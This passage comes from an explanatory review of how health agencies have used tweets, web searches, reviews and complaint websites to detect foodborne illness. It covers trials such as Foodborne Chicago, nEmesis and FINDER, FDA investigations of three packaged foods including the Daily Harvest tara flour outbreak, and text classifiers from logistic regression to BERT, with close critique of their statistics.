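The two groups tied on the broadest measure, shown in the first row. Harris and colleagues also called the failure rates similar, but a gap of ten percentage points would be unusual by chance in groups of this size. The most likely explanation is that the comparison group included complaints unrelated to illness. For example, people also complain to the city about seeing mice in restaurants, and inspectors tend to find mice when they follow up on those complaints.

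Inspectors found unsafe temperatures, which let bacteria multiply, more often after Foodborne Chicago reports than in the other group. This is mildly encouraging, but it amounts to 18 restaurants, when about 11 would have matched the other group's rate. Because the table in the paper compares 29 kinds of violation, at least one difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Leads from Twitter were about as good as the complaints that Chicago's department already acted on, and that was good enough for the city. They accounted for only 6.9% of the department's complaint inspections. Inspectors had worried that Twitter would create too much work, but they accepted it when it didn't.

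### Most people ignore the reply

St. Louis adopted a similar tool, the HealthMap Foodborne Dashboard, in October 2015. Built at Boston Children's Hospital, it listed tweets from within 50 miles of the city that mentioned food poisoning, and health department staff could discard each one or reply with a link to a form. Staff replied to 193 of the 442 tweets the dashboard captured in its first seven months, according to the slides *Using Social Media to Improve Foodborne Illness Reporting* (Harris, Sewalk and Da Silva, 2020). The replies produced 13 reports, only five of them about restaurants within the city's jurisdiction. Other reporting methods brought in 31 reports over the same months.

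*Using Twitter to Identify and Respond to Food Poisoning* (2017), the main study of the project, compared inspections that followed dashboard reports with those that followed other complaints. The share of restaurants with violations did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). With five local reports, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference, so this does not show that the two kinds of lead were equally good. In 2016, inspectors completed nine visits prompted by the dashboard. They found critical violations at two restaurants, only lesser violations at three, and no violations at four.

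Harris, Hinyard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating the Implementation of a Twitter-Based Foodborne Illness Reporting Tool* that once a dashboard report entered the St. Louis complaint database, staff could not tell it from a phone call. Inspectors were therefore effectively blind to the source of each complaint, though nobody had planned the project as a blind experiment. The researchers also interviewed seven employees. Several thought that residents distrusted an unfamiliar account asking for their personal details, and one had heard from an inspector that "nobody uses Twitter". Some inspectors had feared a wave of bogus complaints, but it never came.

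From 29 November 2016 to 27 September 2017, New York City's health department used the Columbia team's classifier to score tweets, and an epidemiologist read every tweet that scored at least 0.5. In *Evaluating Twitter for Foodborne Illness Outbreak Detection in New York City*, Devinney, Bekbay and colleagues (2018) tested the system with a survey and telephone interviews rather than inspections.

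| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets an epidemiologist read | 12,015 |
| Described foodborne illness in the city | 2,288 |
| Authors sent a survey link | 1,778 |
| Clicks on the link | 348 |
| Surveys completed | 27 |
| Confirmed illness linked to a city restaurant | 20 |

Precision was 19%, compared with 56% in the Yelp pilot. Only 1.5% of the people who received a survey completed it, while 21% of Yelp reviewers gave an interview. Tweets often don't name a restaurant, so many are of little use until their authors provide more details. The survey itself seems to have been part of the problem, because there was about one click for every five links sent but only one completed survey for every 13 clicks.

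Nobody had reported any of the 20 confirmed illnesses through 311 or Yelp, so Twitter reached people whom the other channels missed. But staff read about 600 tweets for each confirmed illness. The surveys helped identify two restaurants with several complaints within 30 days, but Devinney and colleagues do not report an outbreak at either.

### Las Vegas works out where people ate

A system called nEmesis inferred which restaurant people had visited from the location of their phones, so they didn't have to fill in a form. The Southern Nevada Health District, which covers Las Vegas, tested it for three months from 2 January 2015. *Deploying nEmesis* (Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked.

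On a typical day, nEmesis collected about 15,900 tweets with precise coordinates. Around 1,000 of them, from 600 people, came from within 50 metres of a place that served food, and the software assigned each to the nearest one. It then tracked everything those 600 people tweeted for the next five days, wherever they went. If a tourist tweeted from a taco restaurant on Friday, flew home, and tweeted about nausea on Sunday, nEmesis would count that against the restaurant even if she never blamed it. This suited Las Vegas, where most diners are visitors who may fall ill after they leave.

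The classifier that judged the tweets was trained on 8,000 that online workers had labelled. Like New York's retrained Yelp classifier, it added up weights for words and short phrases. "Stomachache" raised the score, and "sick of being" lowered it. About 12 tweets a day scored high enough to count as strong signs of illness. A health official saw the restaurants ranked by the number of apparently sick customers and sent inspectors to those near the top.

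In a test on 10,000 tweets, the classifier had a precision of 75% and a recall of 96%. These figures probably overstate how well it worked on live tweets. Sadilek and colleagues put the ratio of sick to healthy tweets at about 1 to 2,500, so 10,000 ordinary tweets would contain about four sick ones, too few to yield a recall of 96%. The test set must have had a much larger share of illness reports than the live stream, which makes high precision easier to reach.

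The inspection trial had a better design than Chicago's. For each restaurant that nEmesis flagged, the researchers chose a control restaurant with a similar location, size, cuisine and type of permit. In each of the 71 pairs, the same inspector gave both restaurants a standard routine inspection without knowing which one nEmesis had flagged.

Inspectors gave the flagged restaurants an average of nine demerits and the controls six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). The difference is not large, since a single major violation adds three demerits and any restaurant with ten or fewer earns an A. Eleven flagged restaurants got a C or worse, compared with seven controls. Sadilek and colleagues call this a 64% improvement, but 11 is 57% more than 7, and a gap of four restaurants between groups of 71 could easily be due to chance. The demerits are better evidence that nEmesis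 picked out somewhat worse kitchens.

The paper claims that full use of nEmesis could prevent more than 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas. The estimate starts by multiplying the four extra restaurants with poor grades by 17.8, the average number of people who fall ill in a reported outbreak. This assumes that each of those restaurants would otherwise have caused an outbreak of average size.

This can't be right. About a tenth of the control restaurants also got a C or worse, and at that rate roughly 1,600 of the district's nearly 16,000 food businesses would too. The district investigates about seven suspected foodborne illness incidents in a typical first quarter. Surveillance misses many outbreaks, but it is hard to believe it misses nearly all outbreaks with 18 victims.

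Sadilek and colleagues also point out that the district carried out only five such investigations during the trial, compared with 11 in the same months a year earlier. But the seven-year average was 7.3, and at that average a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. The unplanned discoveries are more persuasive. nEmesis led inspectors to a food handler who was working while sick with a flu-like illness, and to a seafood business that had no permit. No routine inspection could have found the business, because it wasn't on the district's list.

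### FINDER follows searches instead of tweets

Few people tweet both from a restaurant and about a later stomach illness, but many search the web when they feel ill and carry a phone that records where they have been. Adam Sadilek, who had led the nEmesis work, turned to this much larger source of data at Google. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018) introduced FINDER, a system that combined Google searches with the location histories of users who had agreed to share them.

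The first part of FINDER, trained without human labels, estimated the probability that a search was about foodborne illness. If people who typed a particular search then spent a long time on web pages about food poisoning, the software treated that search as a positive example, and it treated random searches as negative examples. The model used the words of the search along with the titles, addresses and summaries of the results that Google returned. This helped with short or misspelled searches such as "diarhea", because the results gave more information than the search itself.

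To check the model, three doctors and three people without medical training each judged 15,000 searches. The model had an F1 score of 74%. Half of those searches came from a filter designed to catch illness-related ones, so the score would be lower on ordinary search traffic.

The second part of FINDER counted the people who had visited each restaurant and calculated what share of them searched for signs of foodborne illness within three days. If someone had visited several restaurants in that time, the search counted against all of them. The resulting errors mostly average out when there are enough customers. Suppose a man eats at restaurants A, B and C and then searches for "vomiting after eating". His search alone doesn't show which restaurant was the source. If 3% of A's other customers also made such searches, compared with 0.5% at B and C, then A is the likely source.

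Every morning FINDER gave each health department a list of suspect restaurants. Las Vegas used it from May to August 2016 and inspected 61 restaurants as a result. Chicago used it from November 2016 to March 2017 and inspected 71. Inspectors did not know whether FINDER had prompted a visit. The comparison group was the 10,786 other restaurant inspections in the two cities during those months. A restaurant counted as unsafe if its grade reflected a serious violation.

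| Comparison group | Unsafe, FINDER | Unsafe, comparison group | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other inspections | 52.3% of 132 | 24.7% of 10,786 | 3.06 (2.14 to 4.35) | 2.1 |
| Routine inspections | 52.3% of 132 | 22.7% of 9,495 | 3.16 (2.22 to 4.51) | 2.3 |
| Complaint-led inspections, Chicago only | 52.1% of 71 | 39.4% of 1,291 | 1.68 (1.04 to 2.71) | 1.3 |

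FINDER's restaurants were about 2.1 times as likely to be unsafe as the others (52.3% compared with 24.7%). The "3.1 times as likely" in the paper's abstract is an odds ratio. The odds here are the number of unsafe restaurants divided by the number of safe ones. FINDER's restaurants included 69 unsafe and 63 safe, for odds of 1.10, while the others included 2,662 unsafe and 8,124 safe, for odds of 0.33. The ratio of these odds is 3.3, or 3.06 after adjusting for the city and the type of restaurant.

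An odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of rates when events are rare, but it is further from 1 when they are common, as unsafe restaurants were in both groups. The "68% improvement" over complaints also treats an odds ratio as a ratio of rates. FINDER's rate of unsafe restaurants was about 32% higher than the rate for complaints.

Even a ratio of 2.1 is strong evidence that the searches contained information about conditions in kitchens. Inspectors who knew nothing about the searches found serious problems at more than half of the restaurants on FINDER's list and at about a quarter of the rest. The listed restaurants also averaged more critical violations, 0.40 compared with 0.21 for the others after adjustment.

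It is less certain how much of the gap came from the searches, because the researchers did not match each restaurant with a control as the nEmesis team had. They adjusted for a risk level based on how a kitchen prepares food, but not for how busy it was, and FINDER could assess a restaurant only if it had many customers with phones. If busy kitchens tend to have more violations, part of the gap would have come from FINDER picking busy ones.

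The comparison with complaints is more relevant to a health department, since complaints are the other way to learn that a particular restaurant may be making people ill. This comparison excluded Las Vegas, which received only 15 complaints during the trial and whose complaint inspections looked only at the problem reported. Chicago's complaints included those from Foodborne Chicago, so FINDER was being compared with a system that already used Twitter.

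A larger share of the restaurants FINDER flagged were unsafe than of those inspected after complaints, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The interval for the odds ratio, 1.04 to 2.71, implies an unsafe rate for FINDER of between about 40%, barely above the complaint rate, and 64%. Inspectors found about nine more unsafe restaurants among FINDER's 71 than they would have found at the complaint rate. Roughly half of that excess came from just 12 medium-risk restaurants, nine of which were unsafe. Among the high-risk restaurants, which made up most of the list, 47.4% were unsafe for FINDER and 39.4% for complaints, a difference that could be due to chance.

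A wrong flag often wasted little of the inspectors' time, because the restaurant was due for an inspection anyway. Both cities must by law inspect every restaurant once or twice a year, and many of the restaurants FINDER flagged had not yet had their first visit of the year.

### The last restaurant is often not the source

FINDER also provided a rare estimate of how often sick diners would be wrong to blame the last restaurant they visited. Sadilek and colleagues looked at customers of the flagged restaurants who later searched for symptoms, and traced the other restaurants they had visited. The last restaurant before the search was the likely source in 62% of cases, so blaming it would have been wrong in the other 38%. The likely source was the second to last restaurant in 19.4% of cases, the third to last in 11.5%, and an earlier one in 7.2%.

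The figure has limits because nobody interviewed or tested these people, and the "likely source" is the restaurant with the strongest signal in FINDER's data. The researchers also did not observe which restaurants people blamed, and relied on earlier research showing that people tend to blame the last place they ate. Some diners will correctly suspect an earlier restaurant, perhaps because a friend who ate there with them is sick too.

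However, FINDER considered only restaurants visited in the previous three days, so it could not trace an illness to home-cooked chicken, a sick child or a salad eaten five days earlier. The share of all illnesses not caused by the last restaurant visited is therefore probably higher than 38%.

This limits programs that read reviews, however good the software. A classifier that correctly recognises every illness report has a precision of 100% by the usual measure, but if reviewers always blame the last restaurant they visited, more than a third of those reports could name the wrong place. Better software can't correct this mistake because the reviewer believes it and the text contains no sign of it.

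Several complaints about one restaurant are more reliable than a single one. If ten strangers fall ill after eating at the same restaurant and 38% of them blame somewhere else, about six will name the right one, while the other four will probably name several different places. The exception is a very popular restaurant, which will receive more than its share of mistaken complaints because so many people ate there last. FINDER allowed for this by dividing the number of sick customers by the total number of customers. A health department reading reviews can't do the same, because it knows only how many people complained, not how many ate there.

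### A bad kitchen is not an outbreak

All these inspection results measure precision, the share of flags that were correct, and count a flag as correct if inspectors found a violation. Precision is useful to a department deciding where to send its inspectors, but it doesn't measure how many outbreaks the system would catch.

FINDER had very low sensitivity even to unsafe restaurants. Its flags prompted 69 of the 2,731 inspections that found a restaurant unsafe, or 2.5%. This was mostly by design, because the cities had little time for extra inspections and the researchers sent them only the strongest signals. But Sadilek and colleagues acknowledge that FINDER missed some restaurants where complaints had revealed violations, and they recommend it as a supplement to existing methods.

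A violation is also an imperfect sign that a restaurant made someone ill. About a quarter of the ordinary inspections in FINDER's comparison group ended in an unsafe result, and very few of those restaurants can have been having an outbreak. A restaurant that did make people ill can also pass its inspection. If a cook with norovirus contaminates the salads on Saturday and stays home on Monday, an inspector who arrives on Wednesday may find no violations. Later studies disagree on whether signs of illness in reviews correlate with inspection scores at all.

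The meaning of "unsafe" also varies from place to place. *Restaurant inspection data may help strengthen foodborne illness prevention* (Pilet, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 state, local and tribal agencies inspect restaurants in the United States, often under different versions of the federal model food code. The 37.6% in Foodborne Chicago's first year and FINDER's 52.3% across two cities therefore can't be compared with each other, only with the figures for their own comparison groups.

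To measure the system's sensitivity to outbreaks, researchers would list every outbreak that the health department confirmed by any route during the trial, then count how many of the restaurants involved the system had flagged, and how many days earlier. The Las Vegas trial could have provided some of this data, since the district carried out five foodborne illness investigations in those three months. The nEmesis paper does not report whether the software had flagged any of the restaurants investigated. Five cases would have been too few for a firm answer, but even one early flag would have been better evidence that the system could warn of outbreaks than a difference of three demerits.

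### After the trials

None of these systems is known to be running today, but for most of them there is no clear record that they ended. Participedia's *Foodborne Chicago* (2018), an encyclopedia entry last edited in March 2019, lists Foodborne Chicago as ongoing, and there seems to be no public announcement that it closed.

*Health department mines social media*, an article carried by Washington University in St. Louis, shows that the St. Louis account was replying to tweets in June 2018. The City of St. Louis Department of Health still has a web page, *Food Safety STL*, that describes the search for tweets in the present tense. But the page also calls the project "a new initiative", so the text is probably years old and is poor evidence that anyone still reads the dashboard.

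New York appears to have dropped Twitter and kept Yelp. Columbia University's project page lists publications and talks through 2024, but no evaluation of Twitter after the 2018 abstract.

The Southern Nevada Health District won a CDC grant to develop nEmesis further and deploy it permanently across the state. But the 2018 FINDER paper, which Sadilek wrote with the health district's Lauren DiPrete and others, referred to nEmesis in the past tense and did not mention a statewide launch. All the Twitter systems depended on cheap access to tweets, which Twitter later withdrew.

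FINDER's two trials ran for fixed periods, and the 2018 paper discusses wider use as a future possibility. A health department could not have continued the work alone, because the searches and location histories belong to Google, and the company did not publish the code that classified restaurants. Chicago, by contrast, could release Foodborne Chicago's software for other cities to copy.

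## Complaint surges investigated by the FDA in 2022

The programs in New York, Chicago, St. Louis and Las Vegas looked for problems at individual restaurants. Packaged food is harder to monitor, because shops in every state may sell the same product and no single health department sees all the complaints about it. Bazaco and colleagues describe three packaged products that the FDA investigated in 2022, using complaints from a private website each time.

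A complaint website lets anyone report suspected food poisoning, often anonymously. The company that runs the site decides what to ask and may charge health departments for the data. The company doesn't automatically pass complaints to the authorities, though people who post may assume it does. The FDA also takes reports directly, through consumer complaints and an adverse event database. One person can use all of these channels, so the counts below may include duplicates.

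| | Breakfast cereal | Ketogenic shakes | Lentil crumbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website complaints naming the product | 6,272 | 34 | 7 |
| Reports to the FDA | 558 | 6 | 393 |
| Hospitalisations | None known | None reported | 133 |
| Cause | None found | No contaminant found | Probably an ingredient, tara flour |

### A newspaper story and 6,272 complaints

On 1 April 2022, the *New York Post* reported that at least 139 people had complained on iwaspoisoned.com of vomiting and diarrhoea after eating Lucky Charms, a breakfast cereal made by General Mills. Those complaints had come in over nine months, about 15 a month. More than 400 other people complained in the next four days, according to a follow-up story reproduced by Penn State Food Safety (2022), a university blog. The website's total eventually reached 6,272.

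All but two of the 558 reports the FDA itself received between June 2021 and 10 May 2022 also came after the story.

Publicity can prompt people made ill by a product to come forward, but it also prompts reports from people who fell ill by coincidence. Suppose a million people eat the cereal on a given day, and each has a bout of vomiting or diarrhoea once every two years. By chance alone, about 1,400 of them will fall ill within 24 hours of eating it. Most would normally blame something else or nothing, but after reading that the cereal makes people sick, some will remember eating it and report it. Bazaco and colleagues cite earlier research showing that adverse event reports can rise after television coverage of a health scare.

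FDA medical staff reviewed 470 of the website's complaints. Of the 349 that indicated when symptoms began, 96% suggested that they started more than half an hour after eating. In the agency's own database, most reports that included an onset time listed it as between one and 24 hours. Many infections would fit that range, but people who wrongly blame a recent meal would also report similar times.

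Inspectors visited two factories and two suppliers and found nothing significant. Laboratories tested the cereal, samples from the factories and samples from patients without finding a cause. The FDA closed the investigation in September. *FDA finds no link between Lucky Charms, reported illnesses* (Johnson, 2022) noted that experts doubted the cereal was to blame because the cases varied so widely in location and symptoms.

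Bazaco and colleagues conclude that this was not a microbial outbreak related to the cereal. The cereal could still have upset some people's stomachs, but a common cause was unlikely from the start. Dry cereal rarely makes people ill because manufacturers cook it fully, as Food Dive pointed out during the investigation.

The first 139 complaints are more informative than the thousands that followed, because the newspaper can't have caused them. But visitors to the website could read one another's posts, and 15 complaints a month may be normal for such a popular cereal. Counting complaints about similar cereals over the same nine months would help check this. Bazaco and colleagues report such a comparison for the shakes but not for the cereal.

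### A rival shake with almost no complaints

In March 2022, a complaint website sent the FDA an analysis of complaints about protein and meal-replacement shakes. Since January 2021, complaints about one retailer's own brand had risen compared with those about other brands. Most were about its ketogenic shake, which is for people on a very low-carbohydrate diet. The complaint website eventually had 34 complaints about this shake. FDA staff then searched the retailer's website and found 54 customer reviews that described a bad reaction.

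The FDA itself had received only six reports, normally too few to start an investigation. Many people described symptoms that began within 30 minutes and soon passed. Few people see a doctor about an illness like that, so laboratory testing would probably never have detected it.

To judge whether the number of complaints was unusual, the FDA looked up a rival ketogenic shake with a nearly identical label but a different manufacturer. Both shakes were sold nationwide. The rival had no complaints on the website and one report in the FDA's adverse event database, where the suspect shake had four.

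A comparison like this helps rule out explanations unrelated to a fault in the product. If people on ketogenic diets often have upset stomachs, for example, both shakes should attract complaints. The main thing missing is sales figures. If the two shakes were equally likely to prompt a complaint per bottle sold, the suspect shake would have to outsell its rival by about 11 to 1 for a split of 34 to 0 to occur by chance even one time in 20. The website had also singled out this brand because it stood out, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the comparison gives a much better reason to investigate than the 34 complaints alone.

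Chemical and sensory tests of the shakes found nothing unusual. Bazaco and colleagues suggest that some customers may not have tolerated ingredients declared on the label. That is plausible, but the comparison with the rival makes it less likely, because the two labels were almost the same. It could still be right if the amounts of those ingredients differed or if the rival sold far fewer bottles.

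The retailer had already stopped distributing the shake because of its poor reviews, and it withdrew the remaining stock after hearing from the FDA. The reviews had therefore served as a warning before the FDA got involved, although no one had identified a cause.

### Seven complaints about a serious outbreak

Daily Harvest, a meal subscription company, launched its frozen French Lentil + Leek Crumbles in the spring of 2022. It distributed about 28,000 units between 28 April and 17 June, when it began a recall in response to customer complaints, according to the FDA's *Investigation of Adverse Event Reports* (2022). The FDA had received 133 reports by 28 June, 277 by mid-July and 393 by October. The 393 reports came from 39 states and included 133 hospitalisations but no deaths. About 30 people had their gallbladders removed, according to Food Safety News' *FDA says tara flour was likely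 behind illnesses tied to Daily Harvest* (2023). The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that by August the outbreak had put more people in hospital than any other known foodborne outbreak in the United States that year.

News coverage and the recall surely increased these reports too, so a surge after publicity isn't necessarily a false alarm. The crumbles differed from the cereal in the symptoms people reported. Of the 393 reports, 193 mentioned raised liver enzymes, which show up only in a blood test, and 23 mentioned jaundice. Many people who eat a popular food will happen to get diarrhoea, but unexplained liver injury would rarely occur by chance among customers of one small product line.

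The complaint website had only seven complaints that named the crumbles, three of them about liver problems. It had nearly 900 times as many about the cereal. Bazaco and colleagues do not say how many of the seven came before the recall, so it is unclear whether even a system that understood every complaint on the website could have given an early warning.

Customers could more easily complain to Daily Harvest, which sold mostly by subscription and emailed the people who had bought the crumbles. The company received about 470 reports of illness directly, according to The Washington Times (2022). The number of people who ate the crumbles was also small. Seven complaints for 28,000 units is one for every 4,000 units. If shops had sold ten million boxes of the cereal (a hypothetical figure) in the nine months before the newspaper story, its 139 early complaints would come to one for every 72,000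 boxes. The complaint rate for the crumbles would then be about 18 times as high. FINDER made a similar correction for restaurants, but a complaint website usually has no sales figures.

The FDA also used the website to help rule out other foods. Complaints mentioned eight other Daily Harvest products, none more than twice, and the site had a single complaint about another company. These low counts are weak evidence that the other foods were safe, because the product that caused this major outbreak had only seven complaints.

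Bazaco and colleagues don't name the other company. If it was Revive Superfoods, the FDA may have ruled out a product that was also harming people. Revive sold a mango and pineapple smoothie that contained tara flour, the ingredient later suspected in the crumbles. *A food product as a potential serious cause of liver injury* (Chan and Smith, 2023) describes two patients who developed liver injury after drinking a new smoothie made with tara flour, and again when they drank more.

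### The case against tara flour

Tara flour is a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. Daily Harvest had never used it in another product, so it was the natural suspect after tests for bacteria, viruses and common toxins found no explanation.

Craig Hedberg, who worked on the 2010 survey of complaint systems, later studied the outbreak with Melanie Firestone. Their paper, *Unexplained Illnesses Associated With a Subscription Meal Service, 2022* (2025), used a law firm's records of 338 people. At least 1.50% of subscribers who bought one unit of the crumbles fell ill, compared with at least 2.28% of those who bought two and 3.72% of those who bought three or more. Products that shared the crumbles' ingredients except tara flour did not carry the same increased risk.

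All 264 people who completed a food survey had eaten the crumbles, but this is weak evidence because people who contact a law firm about a product already blame it. The rise with the amount bought is better evidence because it is harder to explain by publicity.

Reports on individual patients also link the crumbles to liver injury. Choi, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Characterisation of an outbreak of acute liver injury*, followed 17 people who had eaten the crumbles. Most had abdominal pain and nausea within hours, and doctors identified the liver injury about three days after the meal on average. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs and supplements, describes a family in which the mother, father and one son all developed liver injury after eating the crumbles, while another son who did not eat them stayed well. It also describes a woman who blamed work stress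 when she felt ill after her second meal of crumbles, and became much sicker after a third.

Laboratory work identified a possible mechanism. Chittiboyina, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Is Baikiain in Tara Flour a Causative Agent for the Adverse Events*, found that baikiain, an unusual amino acid, made up 3% of the flour's dry weight. They gave mice one gram of baikiain per kilogram of body weight. Six hours later, the animals' blood level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, was 230 units per litre, compared with 66 in untreated mice.

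The mice received far more baikiain than a person would get from a serving of crumbles. Even if a 113-gram serving were pure tara flour, it would contain only about 3.4 grams of baikiain. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 0.05 grams per kilogram of body weight, a twentieth of the mouse dose. Mice and people process chemicals differently, so the gap doesn't rule baikiain out, but Chittiboyina and colleagues were right to call their explanation a working hypothesis.

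Minnesota's health department compared people who had fallen ill with people who had not, and found that illness was statistically linked to the crumbles but not to tara flour specifically. The study had few cases, so it could easily have missed a real link to the flour.

The FDA (2024) ruled that tara flour was an unapproved food additive because too little was known about its safety, but said it had found "no evidence" that the flour caused the outbreak. *Foodborne illness outbreaks attributed to chemical hazards in the United States, 2011–2025* (Weed, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) lists tara flour in the crumbles as an example of a chemical hazard caused by poor formulation. The list includes suspected as well as confirmed hazards. Weed and colleagues work at the FDA, so at least some of its scientists now treat the flour as the likely cause. The evidence makes tara flour the probable cause,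 though nobody has shown exactly how it harmed people.

### Details that software cannot recover

FDA staff read the shake complaints and reviews by hand. In a February 2025 review, Bazaco and colleagues treated automated reading as a possible future aid, partly because specialised tools are expensive to build for a single investigation. That objection applies less to prompted language models, which don't need new labelled examples for each investigation, unlike classifiers such as those researchers trained on Amazon food reviews. In May 2026, Weed and colleagues described the problems with online reports but didn't discuss language models. Neither paper establishes whether the FDA now uses language models on complaints.

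Even a language model that recognised every report of illness from the cereal would have flagged thousands of real accounts of illness without finding an outbreak. It also couldn't have supplied facts that people left out of their complaints.

Knowing when symptoms began helps investigators tell a fast-acting toxin from an infection and decide which tests to run. The onset time was missing from about 26% of the 470 cereal complaints that the FDA reviewed from the website and from 61% of the 406 reports it analysed from its own database. Bazaco and colleagues generally consider official forms more complete, but the website complaints included the onset time more often.

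The lot number that a manufacturer prints on each batch shows which packages came from the same production run. Without it, investigators can't tell whether fifty complaints about a product come from one bad batch or many unrelated illnesses. Software can read the lot number from a photograph of the packaging, but a post that says only "this cereal made me sick" doesn't include it.

Contact details may be the most valuable of the three, because an investigator who can call the person may be able to get the other two, as well as leftover food for testing, medical records and a list of other recent meals. If a post is anonymous and there is no way to reach its author, the investigation of that case usually ends.

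Bazaco and colleagues recommend that complaint websites either ask for these details or give health officials a way to reach the people who post. The best time to ask for a lot number is when someone fills in the form, because they may still have the package.

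## From trained classifiers to prompted language models, 2019 to 2026

Since 2018, software has become better at recognising reports of illness in what consumers write, though it cannot supply details they leave out, such as lot numbers. The classifier that Columbia's team retrained for New York had an F1 score of 87% for identifying reviews that mentioned someone being ill. Researchers have since tried neural networks, pretrained models such as BERT, and large language models that need only written instructions. Published scores now exceed 90%, but some of the apparent progress comes from differences between the tests.

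### A network that picks out the sentences about illness

In the Yelp illness reports that New York's epidemiologists examined line by line, only about a quarter of the sentences mentioned illness. The rest were about other things, such as the price of the steak or the wait for a table. Labelling every sentence in thousands of reviews would take too long, so Karamanolakis and colleagues designed an attention network that could learn to classify individual sentences from one label per review. New York later adopted it.

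The network first estimates the probability *p* that each sentence describes illness. It then gives each sentence a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, for how much that sentence should count. The probability for the whole review is the weighted average:

p(review) = (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Suppose two of a review's eight sentences describe vomiting. The network gives those two a probability of 0.95 each and the other six 0.05 each. A plain average would be 0.28, too low to flag the review. If the two sentences have weights of 0.9 each and the rest have weights of 0.02 each, the weighted average is 0.89. Training compares only the weighted average with the review's label, and adjusts the weights and sentence probabilities together to bring that average closer to the label.

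The weighted network had an F1 score of 89.6%, compared with 60% for a version that used a plain average. Karamanolakis and colleagues trained the network on 21,551 reviews posted before 2017 and tested it on 2,975 later ones. They also tested two simple keyword filters.

| Method | Precision | Recall of illness reports | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "food poisoning" | 80.1% | 58.1% | 67.3% |
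| Contains "food poisoning", "sick", "vomit" or "diarrhea" | 53.2% | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | 85.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% |
| Attention network | 86.5% | 92.9% | 89.6% |

The four-term filter caught slightly more illness reports than logistic regression, but nearly half its flags were wrong. Its recall may also be overstated, because New York's original program had searched for the same words when selecting most of the labelled reviews, and the researchers could correct for this only roughly.

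The paper's abstract reports "48.6% higher recall" than earlier models and links this to a better chance of finding unknown outbreaks. That figure is for individual sentences, where recall rose from 58.8% to 87.4%. For whole reviews, recall rose by about 5%, from 88.2% to 92.9%. The smaller increase is the relevant one for finding outbreaks, because epidemiologists see a report only if the network flags the whole review.

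Marking sentences can still save reading time, but it can also draw attention away from useful details. In one example from the paper, a diner described a night when she and her boyfriend both had food poisoning. The network highlighted the sentences about violent food poisoning and vomiting. It gave no weight to two sentences an investigator would want, one saying that the couple had eaten nowhere else that day and one blaming the carrot juice.

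### BERT in seven languages

BERT is a language model first trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. A fine-tuned BERT is still a trained classifier, but it starts with a good deal of information about how words relate to each other. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on New York's labelled reviews and tested it on the same 2,975 reviews as before. In English, its F1 score was 91.6%, with precision of 88.1% and recall of 95.4%.

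BERT improved on logistic regression mainly by wrongly flagging fewer reviews. The test set contained 949 illness reports. Logistic regression caught about 913 of them and wrongly flagged about 319 other reviews, while BERT caught about 905 and wrongly flagged about 122. An epidemiologist using BERT would have missed about eight more reports but had nearly 200 fewer irrelevant reviews to read.

The scores in the two Columbia papers aren't on the same scale, so the rise from 89.6% to 91.6% does not by itself show an improvement. On the same reviews, logistic regression scored 86.7% in the 2019 paper and 83.7% in the 2020 paper. One likely reason is that Karamanolakis and colleagues weighted the reviews to correct for how the old program had chosen them, while Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures match a count that weights every review equally.

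For other languages, Liu and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They hoped it could learn to recognise illness reports from labelled English reviews and then find them in languages such as German. In German, 97% of its flags were correct (precision), but it caught only 42% of illness reports (recall). The researchers then used Google Translate to turn the labelled English reviews into German and fine-tuned the model on both the originals and the translations. Recall rose to 94%, and precision fell to 83%.

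The test reviews were also machine translations of the English ones, so nobody knows how well these classifiers would work on reviews originally written in German or Chinese. The researchers acknowledged this and gave examples of real reviews that were mistranslated. One German reviewer wrote that a child "musste brechen" (had to vomit), which Google Translate rendered as "he had to break". A classifier that relied on the English translation missed the report, while the multilingual one caught it from the original.

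The extra languages might not add many reports on Yelp. Language-detection software found about 18,100 New York reviews in the six other languages. If 0.17% of them reported illness, the rate of confirmed flags in the city's pilot, there would be about 31 reports in total. People who write in Chinese may post on other websites, and a department that wanted to reach them would need access to those sites as well as a classifier.

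### Recalls and outbreaks as substitutes for labels

Some researchers used official records instead of paying experts to label data. *Detecting reports of unsafe foods in consumer product reviews* matched 1,297,156 Amazon reviews against FDA food recalls from 2012 to 2014. Only 5,149 reviews, or 0.4%, were linked to a recalled product. BERT identified reviews of unsafe food better than the other models tested, with a precision of 78%, a recall of 71% and an F1 score of 74%.

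The target was much rarer in the Amazon test than in the Yelp tests, and a recall is a rougher guide than an epidemiologist's judgement, so these lower scores do not mean that BERT handles Amazon reviews badly. The FDA's recalls include products with mislabelled allergens, which harm only some buyers, and many people who buy a recalled product get a good package. A review can also describe a real illness from a product that was never recalled.

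The team found words similar to those in recall notices in more than 20,000 reviews, mostly of products that had not been recalled, and suggested that many more products might have deserved a recall or an investigation. That is possible, but the 2022 cereal complaints are a reason for caution, because a popular food will always have some customers who fall ill by coincidence.

*UCE-FID* (2023) used a real outbreak to check a classifier trained on tweets. In 2021, investigators linked 31 *Salmonella* cases in four states to packaged salad greens. The classifier detected a rise between May and August in tweets about foodborne illness that mentioned "salad" or "greens", which the paper presents as a possible early signal. The evidence is weak because the rise began before the first known patient fell ill on 10 June, and people eat more salad in summer. Even a few hundred cases would be unlikely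 to produce a visible rise if only one sick person in a hundred posts. The researchers also chose the two words after the outbreak, when they already knew what to look for.

Weak tests were common in this period. *Foodborne Event Detection Based on Social Media Mining*, a systematic review covering a decade of studies, rated 15 of them at high risk of bias in how they chose their participants and another 15 at unclear risk. It rated 21 at high risk of bias in the outcomes they used.

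### The UK agency tests prompted models

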